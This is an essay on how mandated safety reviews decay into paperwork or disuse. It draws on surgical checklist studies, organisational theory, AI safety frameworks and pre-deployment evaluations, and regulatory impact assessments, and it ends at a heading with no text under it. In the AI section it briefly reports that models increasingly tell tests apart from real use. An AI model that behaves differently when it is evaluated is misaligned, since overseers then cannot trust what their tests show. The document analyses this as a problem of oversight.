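# Why mandated safety reviews decay into formality or disuse

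## The parts of a safety review and how decay is measured

A mandated safety review is a check that a law, a policy or a public commitment obliges an organisation to make before it takes a risky step. Surgical teams go through a checklist before the first incision, ministries estimate the effects of a draft law, and AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Researchers in several fields have found such reviews turning into paperwork, or dropping out of use while the rule that requires them remains in force. One hospital's records listed the surgical checklist as completed in 100% of operations, but observers in the operating theatre put the figure at 3.5%.

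The gap between those two numbers may reflect decay, with staff using the checklist properly at first and less carefully later, or staff may never have used it properly. To tell which happened, researchers need to define what a review consists of and measure it more than once.

### Five parts

Any review has a trigger, evidence, a reviewer, a verdict and a consequence.

The trigger is the condition that makes the review due, such as a surgical incision, a draft law or a model reaching a set capability. It fails when the risky step can go ahead without meeting the condition, as when someone splits a large project into small ones that each fall below the size limit. It also fails when the condition is worded too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a given case meets it.

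Evidence is whatever the reviewer gets to look at. It can be outdated or sparse, or come entirely from people who want the step approved. A reviewer can miss the one fact that matters as easily when it is in a very long document as when a short one omits it.

The reviewer is the person or body that examines the evidence, and needs time, skill and enough standing to object. A nurse who reads the checklist aloud to a surgeon who is not listening is a reviewer in name only. The verdict is the reviewer's judgement. It fails when only one answer is available, as on a form with a box for "complete" and none for "stop". The consequence is what happens because of the verdict. It fails when an objection is recorded but the work goes ahead on schedule.

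A failure in any one part can reduce a review to a formality, even if the other four remain intact. Some failures are much easier to detect from paperwork than others, because evidence and verdicts are documented but a reviewer's attention mostly is not.

### Formality, disuse and their lookalikes

A review has decayed into *formality* when it still takes place and leaves a record but no longer affects decisions. It has fallen into *disuse* when people skip it, exempt themselves from it or abandon it, although the requirement still stands or was in force until recently. Formality can lead to disuse, because an organisation that has learnt to treat a review as paperwork has little reason to defend it when somebody proposes dropping it to save time.

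Formality and disuse describe a review's present state, whereas decay means that the review once did more than it does now. Staff may drift away from a procedure year by year, for instance through normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because no disaster has followed it. But some reviews are ineffective from the start. Someone writes the form to satisfy an insurer or a minister, nobody gives the reviewer any power, and the decisions are the same as they would have been without the review. Calling this decay misdirects efforts to fix it, because there is no earlier working version to restore.

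A justified revision can also look like decay. If a hospital drops a checklist item because trials found it useless, the shorter review may be just as good, or better if the team now pays more attention to the remaining items. Two questions help distinguish justified revision from decay: whether the reason for the change existed before the review became inconvenient for someone, and whether the new version catches about as many serious faults as the old one. Neither is easy to answer from outside, and the second requires measurement.

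### Four measures

Coverage is the share of cases meeting the trigger that have a record of a completed review. It is easy to collect, and organisations publish it. CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL)* (2023) gives one hospital's coverage for every half-year from 2013 to 2019. It never fell below 97.49%, and it was exactly 100% in both halves of 2016 (3,958 of 3,958 operations, then 3,590 of 3,590). Over the seven years, staff recorded a completed checklist for about 98.6% of some 59,000 operations. The hospital's teams may have been exemplary, but these figures would look the same whether the conversation in the theatre was getting better, getting worse or not happening.

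Fidelity is how closely the review as performed matches the review as designed, and measuring it usually requires an observer. In *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), a study of 294 operations in Britain, observers scored the quality of the "time-out", one of the checklist's set pauses. They noted whether the team communicated every item of information, whether everyone was present and whether people took an active part. British hospitals' own audits had reported high compliance. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018), independent observers followed all three phases of the checklist at an Austrian university hospital in 2015 and 2016, and rated compliance on each audit day on a four-point scale. People tend to behave better when watched, so a fidelity score is more likely to be too high than too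 low.

The share of decisions changed is the proportion of reviews that caused the organisation to stop, delay or alter its plan. This measure can overstate the effect of reviews if a ministry counts a corrected typing error as a change. It can also understate their effect, because a company that expects a strict review may fix the fault before it submits anything, leaving the review with no decision to change.

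Outcomes are the harms themselves, such as deaths, accidents and polluted rivers. The review exists to prevent them, but they are often rare and slow to appear, and they have many other causes. Researchers who study corporate responsibility face the same problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) includes a call for researchers to move from studying whether companies carry out an activity to studying how it affects the environment and society. The four measures are listed here roughly in order of increasing relevance and difficulty of collection, which partly explains why organisations so often report coverage.

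### What a hollow review costs

A short formula connects the parts to the measures. The harm that an average review prevents is

**p × d × a × H**

where *p* is the share of proposals with a serious fault, *d* the chance that the review finds the fault, *a* the chance that the finding changes the decision, and *H* the harm that the change avoids. The evidence and the reviewer mostly determine *d*, while the verdict and the consequence mostly determine *a*. The trigger comes in beforehand, because it settles how many risky steps get a review at all. Disuse shrinks that number. Formality leaves it alone and eats away at *d* and *a*.

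In an invented example, 2% of proposals carry a serious fault, a working review finds 80% of these (*d* = 0.8), and a finding changes the decision 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9). Then 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0144, so 1.44% of reviews stop a fault. If attention slips until *d* is 0.3, and managers get used to overriding objections until *a* is 0.2, the share falls to 0.12%, a twelfth of what it was, while recorded completion stays at 100%.

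| Per 10,000 reviews | Working review | Hollow review |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as complete | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Proposals with a serious fault | 200 | 200 |
| Faults found | 160 | 60 |
| Decisions changed | 144 | 12 |

Because the terms multiply, repairing only one of them restores only part of the review's effect. If better training restores *d* to 0.8 but managers still ignore four findings in five, 0.32% of reviews stop a fault. If managers start acting on findings again but reviewers still find only three faults in ten, 0.54% do. Both figures are well under half the former rate.

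The formula omits the harm done by false alarms and the effect of the review on *p*, which falls when people respect the review and clean up their proposals beforehand. *H* also varies if reviewers catch the small faults and miss the large ones. In practice, the files show how often decisions changed, but not *p*, *d* and *a* separately. If the share of changed decisions falls from 1.44% to 0.12%, reviewers may have stopped looking, or proposals may have improved until only one in 600 had a serious fault. An organisation can check whether reviewers are still looking by planting a known flaw, called a seeded fault, and seeing whether they find it.

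The problem is worse when an organisation runs few reviews. One that runs 500 a year can expect the working review to stop about seven faults annually and the hollow review to stop fewer than one, so managers can see the difference quickly. With ten reviews a year, the working review stops nothing in about 86% of years, and the hollow review stops nothing in about 99%. Managers could watch for several years without learning which one they had. A company that releases a handful of major AI models a year has this problem.

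### Measuring the same review twice

Showing decay requires measuring the same review repeatedly with the same method. Most studies measure fidelity only once, and a single result of 30% could reflect a fall from 80%, a rise from 10%, or no change since the review began.

The complaint is familiar in research on codes of conduct, the rules on pay, hours and safety that multinational companies set for their suppliers. (Companies check compliance through recurring audits rather than a review before a single risky step, but the measurement problem is the same.) *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2014) objects that most of this research collects data once and relies on people's memories to reconstruct the past. The study instead uses two rounds of interviews. In 2004, interviewers questioned more than 100 workers from nine Chinese toy suppliers, unannounced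 and away from the factories. In 2009, interviewers used a similar method with more than 100 workers from four of the nine suppliers.

In 2004 the four suppliers broke most of the eight criteria, and three of them told workers what to say to auditors. By 2009 all four paid the minimum wage and the correct overtime rates and gave safety training, and only one still coached its workers. But all four still exceeded the limits on working hours in peak season, two fell short on insurance, and some workers wore protective equipment only during audits. A researcher who visited only in 2004 would have concluded that the codes were a façade. However, the sample is very small and includes only factories that still supplied the Swedish retailers in the study five years later, so it may have missed suppliers that got worse.

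Results were worse in a much larger sample. Egels-Zandén cites an analysis by Locke and colleagues of Nike's ratings of 800 factories in 51 countries, in which 36% of factories declined over time, about 20% improved and the rest did not improve. Nike's own auditors produced the ratings, and the quality of corporate audits is disputed. Even so, the repeated ratings revealed different trends within a single programme, which a single round of ratings would have missed.

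### Ceremony, decoupling and the audit society

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic sociological explanation of why an organisation would keep performing a review that does nothing. Meyer and Rowan argue that every society has shared ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel office, qualified professionals and a safety department. An organisation that adopts these elements gains legitimacy, and with it money, staff and protection from blame, whether or not the elements improve its work. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which a firm needs to avoid a charge of negligence, regardless of whether anyone enforces them. Another is the economic analysis that a firm commissions "though no one may read, understand, or believe" it. If the plan fails, managers can point to the analysis as proof that they were prudent.

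General rules fit particular work badly, and following them to the letter takes time. The organisations Meyer and Rowan describe respond by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal structure intact while letting daily work depart from it. This lasts only if nobody examines the work too closely, so managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone, goals become vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), and inspection becomes a ceremony. Outsiders such as accreditors, boards and government agencies go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because they find trust more comfortable than inspection.

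Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, a mandated review can start out decoupled from actual practice and never decline, and the organisation then has a motive not to collect the data that would expose the gap. The theory explains formality better than disuse, because an organisation would want to keep the ceremony. One would expect disuse where outsiders have stopped caring about the ceremony too. Meyer and Rowan offer propositions and illustrations but no measurements.

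Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. *Policy–practice decoupling* is the gap Meyer and Rowan had in mind, in which an organisation has a rule but does not follow it, as when a surgical team ticks boxes without speaking. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call this the "classic" notion. In *means–ends decoupling*, the organisation follows the rule faithfully but the rule does not serve its purpose, as when the team reads out every item with care and patients fare no better. Measuring fidelity will not detect this second kind, because the score can be perfect.

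Bromley and Powell think the means–ends gap is now the more common and consequential of the two, because outside demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies state. They expect that monitoring an activity whose link to its goal is unclear will make the organisation more complex, keep it in permanent reform and draw resources away from its core goals. If they are right, responding to skipped reviews by monitoring more closely whether people perform them can produce diligent reviews that prevent little.

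Power, an accounting scholar, makes a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. Since the early 1980s, auditing has spread in Britain and North America from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, and Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors can seldom watch the surgery or the teaching, so they check the organisation's system for controlling the work, and the organisation learns to produce the records they need. Power's account would lead one to expect records like checklist completion rates, which are easy to verify but only indirectly reflect what happens during surgery.

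Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, accepts that Power's terms are very widely used but disputes his diagnosis. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers criticism with a model of the audit trail as a "formative process", meaning that making the trail helps to shape the organisation that makes it. This suggests one way a sound review could decay, because staff who must document every check may come to treat the documentation as the job.

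### When ceremony turns into practice

There is a reasonable case for tolerating some ceremony. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. They argue that people who publicly support a structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and that this good faith may make the organisation more effective in the long run. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, explore a similar possibility through the Equator Principles, a standard under which banks assess the environmental and social risks of large projects before financing them. Creeping commitment is the idea that a bank may sign for the sake of appearances and later be held to what it signed.

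A summary by the University of Lausanne (2016) describes a mathematical model, by Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn, of when leniency is beneficial. Firms in the model can ignore a practice, adopt it for show or adopt it in earnest, and outsiders either can or cannot see which. Of the sequences the researchers compare, opacity followed by transparency leads the most firms to adopt in earnest. While outsiders cannot see what firms do, many adopt for show because it is cheap. Firms that adopted in earnest then cannot distinguish themselves, so they press for measures that expose every firm's conduct, and this exposure leads others to adopt in earnest too.

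The result depends on firms rarely jumping straight from nothing to serious adoption, and seldom going back once they have adopted a practice. The second assumption matters more. It implies that decay is rare, but in Nike's ratings more than a third of factories lost ground. Where reviews do decay, everyone may learn from a lenient start that the review is for show.

Documented cases of "recoupling", in which a hollow policy becomes real, often involve outside pressure. Egels-Zandén's literature survey includes American employers who adopted antidiscrimination measures for show. When federal enforcement went from weak to strong, they hired specialists who gradually made the policies real. The type of demand also matters. General guidelines tend to stay separate from practice, demands that alter routines have a partial effect, and demands aimed directly at outcomes have the strongest effect.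 Change can also come from within, as when an accounting ritual slowly altered how senior managers thought. For the toy suppliers, Egels-Zandén points to trusting relations with buyers and to accident. An empty review can therefore be worth keeping if someone is likely to use it later, but the fact that the review takes place is weak grounds for expecting that.

### Three reviews of AI systems

AI companies have adopted three procedures that fit the five-part description. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. These frameworks often set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most AI risk management remains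 voluntary.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators must present them to a regulator.

A *pre-deployment evaluation* tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the company releases it or puts it to use. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because these tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They also report that reliable testing became harder as models more often distinguished tests from real use.

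## Recorded but not performed: surgical checklists

Surgery is a good place to compare the record of a review with what people actually did, because the review takes a few minutes in one room and an observer can watch all of it. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in June 2008, and health authorities soon began to require it. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* reports that a national safety agency told every hospital in England and Wales to introduce the checklist by February 2010.

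### Three pauses in an operation

The original checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud at three points.

*Sign-in* comes before the anaesthetic, while the patient can still answer questions. A nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, procedure, surgical site and consent. They check that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also go over allergies, possible airway problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, so that the right equipment and fluids are at hand.

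*Time-out* comes just before the first incision. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again, as a last chance to avoid operating on the wrong person or body part. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each describe what might go wrong. Someone confirms that the patient has had, within the past hour, any antibiotics needed to prevent infection, and that the right scans are on display.

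*Sign-out* comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete, so that none are left inside the patient. The nurse also confirms that any specimen is labeled with the right name. The team then discusses what the patient will need during recovery.

Some of these items are physical checks that staff might do without a checklist. Others, such as the introductions and the discussion of what might go wrong, can only be done by talking.

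### From eight hospitals to a whole province

The checklist's reputation rests on a study in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila, and Ifakara in Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 surgical patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

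Besides the checklist, each of these hospitals had a local project leader, management's backing and data on its own weak points. Staff received lectures, written material or direct guidance, and the lead researchers visited every site.

Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as timely antibiotics and a sponge count, but did not report how often teams completed the checklist itself. The share of patients who received all six steps rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. So even in the study that made the checklist famous, more than two in five patients did not receive all six.

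The gains also did not follow those six steps closely. At one hospital in a rich country, the share of patients receiving all six hardly changed (94.1% before, 94.2% after), yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At a hospital in a poorer country, no patient received all six in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Antibiotics could explain much of the second case, since the share of patients who got them on time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. The first case is harder to explain. The new briefings may have helped, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but being in the study at all may still have affected it.

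From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined 101 hospitals, 37 of which had started using a checklist in April 2010. For each hospital, the study compared three months of surgery before the checklist with three months after it, excluding the three months on either side of its introduction. The comparison covered 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after.

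The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. The hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% in every later period.

### What observers saw

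Nobody observed operations for the Ontario study, so its 98% figure relies on the hospitals' own reports. Researchers elsewhere have compared such figures with what happens in the operating room.

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* reports on 294 operations in five British hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 87% of the operations and a sign-out in 9%, and they covered all the information in 55% of the time-outs. The hospitals were under the same national mandate, but the share of operations with a time-out ranged from 42% to 100% between them. The share did not differ by surgical specialty, so it probably depends more on how each hospital is run than on the type of surgery.

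The widest gap, mentioned earlier, was at a hospital in Adelaide, where compliance was 100% on paper and 3.5% under observation. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues tried to close it over four improvement cycles, each time planning a change, trying it, studying the result and adjusting (*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, 2021). They replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign across the professions, coached particular staff and changed the process when staff complained. Over five rounds of direct observation, compliance rose to 63%.

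That is a large improvement, but more than a third of operations still fell short. The hospital made the changes together and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Changing the format alone may greatly improve completion. OR Manager describes a hospital system that put the checklist on a large central screen for the anaesthetist to operate, after which the share of cases with every item completed rose from 2.1% to 86.3%.

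*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the electronic records of the same operations. On average, the records showed 89% of the items on the hospital's 28-item checklist as complete, while the researchers heard staff address 47% at the right time. Every team held some form of sign-in and time-out, so a simple yes-or-no measure of checklist use would have missed most of this difference.

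| Checklist item | Heard on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign-in) | 100% | 87% |
| Procedure (sign-in) | 60% | 100% |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 11% | 69% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |
| Surgeon's expected critical events | 69% | 91% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |
| Patient correctly positioned (time-out) | 0% | 96% |

The video figures understate how much staff checked, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud during the correct phase. Staff checked the pulse oximeter, for example, but usually without saying so. They counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. They also discussed the patient's position before the anaesthetic instead of at the time-out. They even confirmed the patient's identity more often than they ticked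 the box for it, as the first row of the table shows. The gap for introductions is better evidence that staff recorded steps they had not performed, because a team cannot introduce itself silently. Staff ticked the box for introductions in 43 operations but introduced themselves in only three.

A second video study, *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same gap. It covered 212 blood-vessel procedures in a hybrid operating room, which combines surgery with imaging. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but the recordings showed that they completed 46.8%. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and less thorough when they did. They may have learnt over the years that skipping it has no consequences, or younger surgeons may have trained with the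 checklist from the start. A single round of observation cannot separate these explanations.

Some hospitals perform the checklist more faithfully. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observers at a Swiss academic hospital watched 72 time-outs, and the team read the whole checklist as the protocol required in 87% of observations. Staff openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of the sessions, so some may have followed the protocol more closely because they were being watched.

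Staff can also complete the checklist without everyone taking part. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy*, observed 100 operations at one of the eight original pilot hospitals, in Auckland, and 100 at a neighbouring hospital that had introduced the checklist independently. The pilot hospital held a time-out in 99% of operations and its neighbour in 48%. But two or more of the professional groups took part more often at the neighbour, where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the job of leading the checklist, while nurses always led it at the pilot hospital. An audit of completion alone would have ranked the pilot hospital far ahead and missed its lower participation.

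### How ticks take the place of checks

These findings suggest a process with three steps, although no study has followed one hospital through all of them.

The hospital needs a number, and the audit counts completed forms because they are easiest to count. In Ontario, the published figure was the share of operations with a checklist. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically judged whether each operation qualified.

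Next, staff learn which lapses an audit can detect. A manager may ask about a blank box, but the form doesn't show whether half the room ignored the time-out. At the Copenhagen hospital, only the operating-room nurses could tick the boxes, and gynaecologists took part in just two of the 45 sign-ins. A nurse in that position can complete the form alone, even though the conversation requires other people. The nurse may tick a box honestly, having seen the oximeter working and reasonably concluded that the item was done. After enough operations, ticking the remaining boxes becomes routine.

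Finally, managers see a figure near 100% and have no reason to pay for training or observation. Until the video study, the Copenhagen hospital relied on those same electronic records to learn how its staff used the checklist. Brown and colleagues warn that hospitals relying on paper audits may be unaware of serious safety problems. The Physician-Patient Alliance for Health & Safety (2016) quotes a similar warning from the researchers Catchpole and Russ that high compliance "is no guarantee that the task is well-executed".

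The middle step has the weakest evidence. Almost all of these studies measured performance once, or again only after trying to improve it, so they cannot show decay. There is a good case that the sign-out never worked. It comes when the nurses and the anaesthetist are busy and the senior surgeon may already have left. Even at the Auckland pilot hospital, observers saw it in only 22% of operations. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often the eight hospitals held their briefings and debriefings, so there is no earlier figure to compare with that 22%.

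### A decline within one year

One study did observe an unchanged sign-out twice with the same method. In *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out*, Tully, Ng and colleagues (2021) tested whether a better-timed sign-out would get more people to take part in two departments of an Oxford hospital trust. Vascular surgery got a new sign-out, and orthopaedics kept the standard one as a control. Observers watched both departments from April to June 2017 and again from September to December.

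They chose the new timing by measuring how busy each team member was during seven operations, looking at 28 minutes around each of three moments near the end of surgery. Everyone was free for three of those minutes around the nurses' final count, two around the patient's transfer to a trolley, and ten just after the surgeon closed the wound. The redesigned sign-out therefore began at that point, before anyone removed the surgical drapes. A nurse addressed the surgeon directly, and the surgeon repeated the information back. A second part of the sign-out took place in the recovery room.

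| Sign-outs | Orthopaedics, before | Orthopaedics, after | Vascular, before | Vascular, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations observed | 76 | 41 | 34 | 34 |
| Fully completed | 48 (63%) | 30 (73%) | 23 (68%) | 29 (85%) |
| Not done | 3 (4%) | 5 (12%) | 3 (9%) | 1 (3%) |
| Team took an active part | 53 (70%) | 19 (46%) | 21 (62%) | 31 (91%) |

In orthopaedics, where the sign-out had not changed, full completion rose while active participation fell by a third. An audit of completed forms would have shown progress. The trust's own 2018 audit reported 90–100% compliance with the checklist. Tully and colleagues suspect that such audits continue because missing the target can bring disciplinary and financial penalties.

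The fall in participation is statistically significant. The rise in full completion is not significant on its own, because a difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports a significant change in completion, but its figure matches a comparison that also includes partial and omitted sign-outs. The safer reading is that participation dropped and completion did not.

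Whether this counts as decay is less certain. The checklist had been compulsory for seven years by then, so the study measured a change over several months in an established routine rather than the first loss of enthusiasm. Some observers dropped out during the first period, and observers agreed only moderately on who was taking an active part. Staff may also have made an effort for the observers in spring and grown used to them by autumn, in which case the 46% would be closer to normal behaviour than the 70%.

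The vascular results have a similar weakness, since staff helped design the new sign-out and may have been keen on it at first. Still, the results suggest trying to move the review to a better time before turning to more intensive remedies such as video feedback or audio audits.

### Why deaths barely fell in Ontario

Checklists that were recorded but not performed would explain the Ontario result, and several people immediately offered that explanation. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote the editorial that accompanied the study. The central objection is in the title of a piece in The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In Longwoods, people who had led the checklist's introduction in Canada wrote that the study's methods troubled them and that its publication might harm patients. They had a stake in the outcome, but the objection about self-reported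 figures is sound.

Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may be the reason. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients with a completed checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while those with a partial or missing checklist did no better than before. Much of that difference probably has another cause. A team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to leave a form unfinished, so the incomplete forms would cluster among the sickest patients.

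In the Ontario data, hospitals that adopted the checklist before the rush of April 2010 gained no more than those that adopted it later. This is indirect evidence that commitment was not what mattered, if early adopters were more committed. But early adoption is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, and it is weak evidence of what teams did in the first few months, let alone years later.

The implementation argument also concerns training. The province did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special intervention. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a much more extensive programme in South Carolina, which was voluntary, had twelve parts and was based on the view that the checklist works only if surgical teams change their behaviour.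 Each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Haynes, who had led the eight-hospital study, reported with colleagues in 2017 that deaths after surgery fell in the hospitals that completed the programme but not in the state's other hospitals. But hospitals chose whether to join and whether to finish, so those that finished might have improved anyway.

Training does not guarantee fewer deaths either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including an American study of 6,935 patients in which the hospital provided team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths stayed about the same (0.9% before, 1.0% after).

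Short follow-up is a weaker explanation. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and the eight-hospital study found a large drop in deaths even though data collection began in the first week of checklist use. Teams with less support might need longer to change their habits, and Scotland's experience is consistent with that. Its hospitals introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analysed all admissions to acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. HealthDay (2019) reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative reduction in deaths. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 a year during its introduction and 0.019 a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement,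 which makes a general advance in hospital care a less likely cause.

Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist alongside other surgical safety measures, as Scotland's national clinical director acknowledged in comments carried by Medical Xpress (2019), so the Scottish figures cannot show the checklist's effect on its own. Gawande, who co-wrote the study, had led the checklist's development and advised the Scottish programme. Ontario's result is less impressive but easier to interpret, because there was no other province-wide effort to improve surgery at the time.

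The remaining explanation is low baseline mortality. Where few patients die, even a good checklist can prevent few deaths, and about 60% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery. In the harm formula, *p* and *H* would both be small. The eight-hospital study offers some support, since the fall in deaths at its richer hospitals (from 0.9% to 0.6%) was not statistically significant. But a low baseline should reduce the number of lives saved more than the proportion. In Ontario's emergency operations, where the death rate was more than six times the average, deaths fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a relative drop of about 9%, which was similar to the drop for surgery overall. Scotland also started from a low rate. MDDUS's *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019) gives the later rate as 0.46 deaths per 100 procedures, which implies a starting rate of about 0.73, close to Ontario's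 0.71.

The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. They rule out a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals, but not a modest benefit, so they don't prove that the checklist did nothing. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and the checklist caused it, it saved about 64 lives in three months. Poor implementation is the most plausible reason the effect was not larger, given what observers have seen elsewhere, but this is a guess without observers in Ontario's operating rooms.

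## Written after the decision or skipped: regulatory impact assessments

A regulatory impact assessment studies what a proposed law or rule would do. At the European Commission, the EU executive that in principle has the sole right to propose EU laws, an assessment takes more than a year on average. The Commission's leaders often know what they want long before an assessment could be ready. They can have officials write it to fit a choice already made, which makes it a formality, or they can go ahead without one.

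### From problem to decision

Officials first define the problem, including whom it affects and how it would develop without a new law. They then set out several options, including doing nothing, and estimate the economic, social and environmental effects of each. A scrutiny body checks the draft. In the EU this is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, whose opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative. Under the European Commission's rules, officials must revise and resubmit a draft that gets a negative opinion. After two negative opinions, only a vice-president of the Commission can take the proposal further. The commissioners make the final decision, and the board has no say over the policy.

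An assessment is most useful for comparing options, but the comparison suffers when the decision has already been made. Suppose option A would bring net benefits of €40 million and option B €70 million. If a minister has already promised A, officials may compare it only with doing nothing and with a version of A so strict that nobody wants it. A then comes out best, and the assessment omits the extra €30 million that B would bring. A reviewer who checks only the calculations will find no fault, because they are all correct.

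In the EU, national governments or the European Parliament often prescribe the preferred option before the assessment begins, according to *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), an overview by the think tank Bruegel. *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 143 assessments from 2019 to 2024 for the Parliament's research service. A third did not offer fully realistic alternatives, down from about half in the previous term. In some, the options were built around one another.

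Politicians can also commit themselves while the study is under way. *Make impact assessments great again* (2026), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, describes how Commissioner Hoekstra announced that the EU's carbon market would include permanent carbon removals. Officials and consultants were still working on the impact assessment for that market's revision. They could still have advised against the idea, but the commissioner would then have had to retract a public promise. Britain's scrutiny body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, says in its *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025* that it hopes to advise ministers earlier, so that the evidence can inform their choice.

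### What American analyses changed

Federal agencies in the United States have had to analyse the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1981. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews these analyses. Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, examined 74 analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations. More than 70% gave no figure for net benefits, and many included little discussion of alternatives. Quality varied widely but showed no clear trend over time, which suggests that the review was weak from early on rather than decaying.

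Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013), in *Continuity, Change, and Priorities*, scored the analyses behind economically significant rules that agencies proposed from 2008 to 2010. They rated the quality of each analysis and how much the agency appeared to have used it. Quality was generally low. More conservative agencies tended to produce better analysis under Obama, and more liberal agencies under Bush. They suggest this is probably because an agency close to the president's priorities can get its rules through review without a good analysis.

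If analysis guided decisions, better-analysed rules should bring larger net benefits. *The Triumph of Regulatory Politics* (Shapiro and Morrall, 2012) tested this on 109 rules from 2000 to 2009 and found little relationship between the quality of the analysis and net benefits. Political factors were better predictors, as the rules with the highest net benefits had attracted few public comments and had not been rushed out at the end of an administration. But the net benefits were the agencies' own estimates, so a poor analysis could also have distorted the outcome measure. The sample also leaves out bad rules that agencies dropped after analysing them, and analysis may do the most good in those cases.

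In January 2025, a US executive order told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one and to keep the total cost of new rules, after counting savings from repeals, below zero. That limit gives agencies reason to count costs carefully but little reason to measure benefits. In February, another order extended White House review to independent regulators, which had mostly been outside it. But in April, a presidential memorandum told agencies to repeal rules they judged unlawful, and to do so without first inviting public comment wherever the law's "good cause" exception allowed. Agencies themselves are the first to judge whether that exception applies.

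### The urgency exception in Brussels

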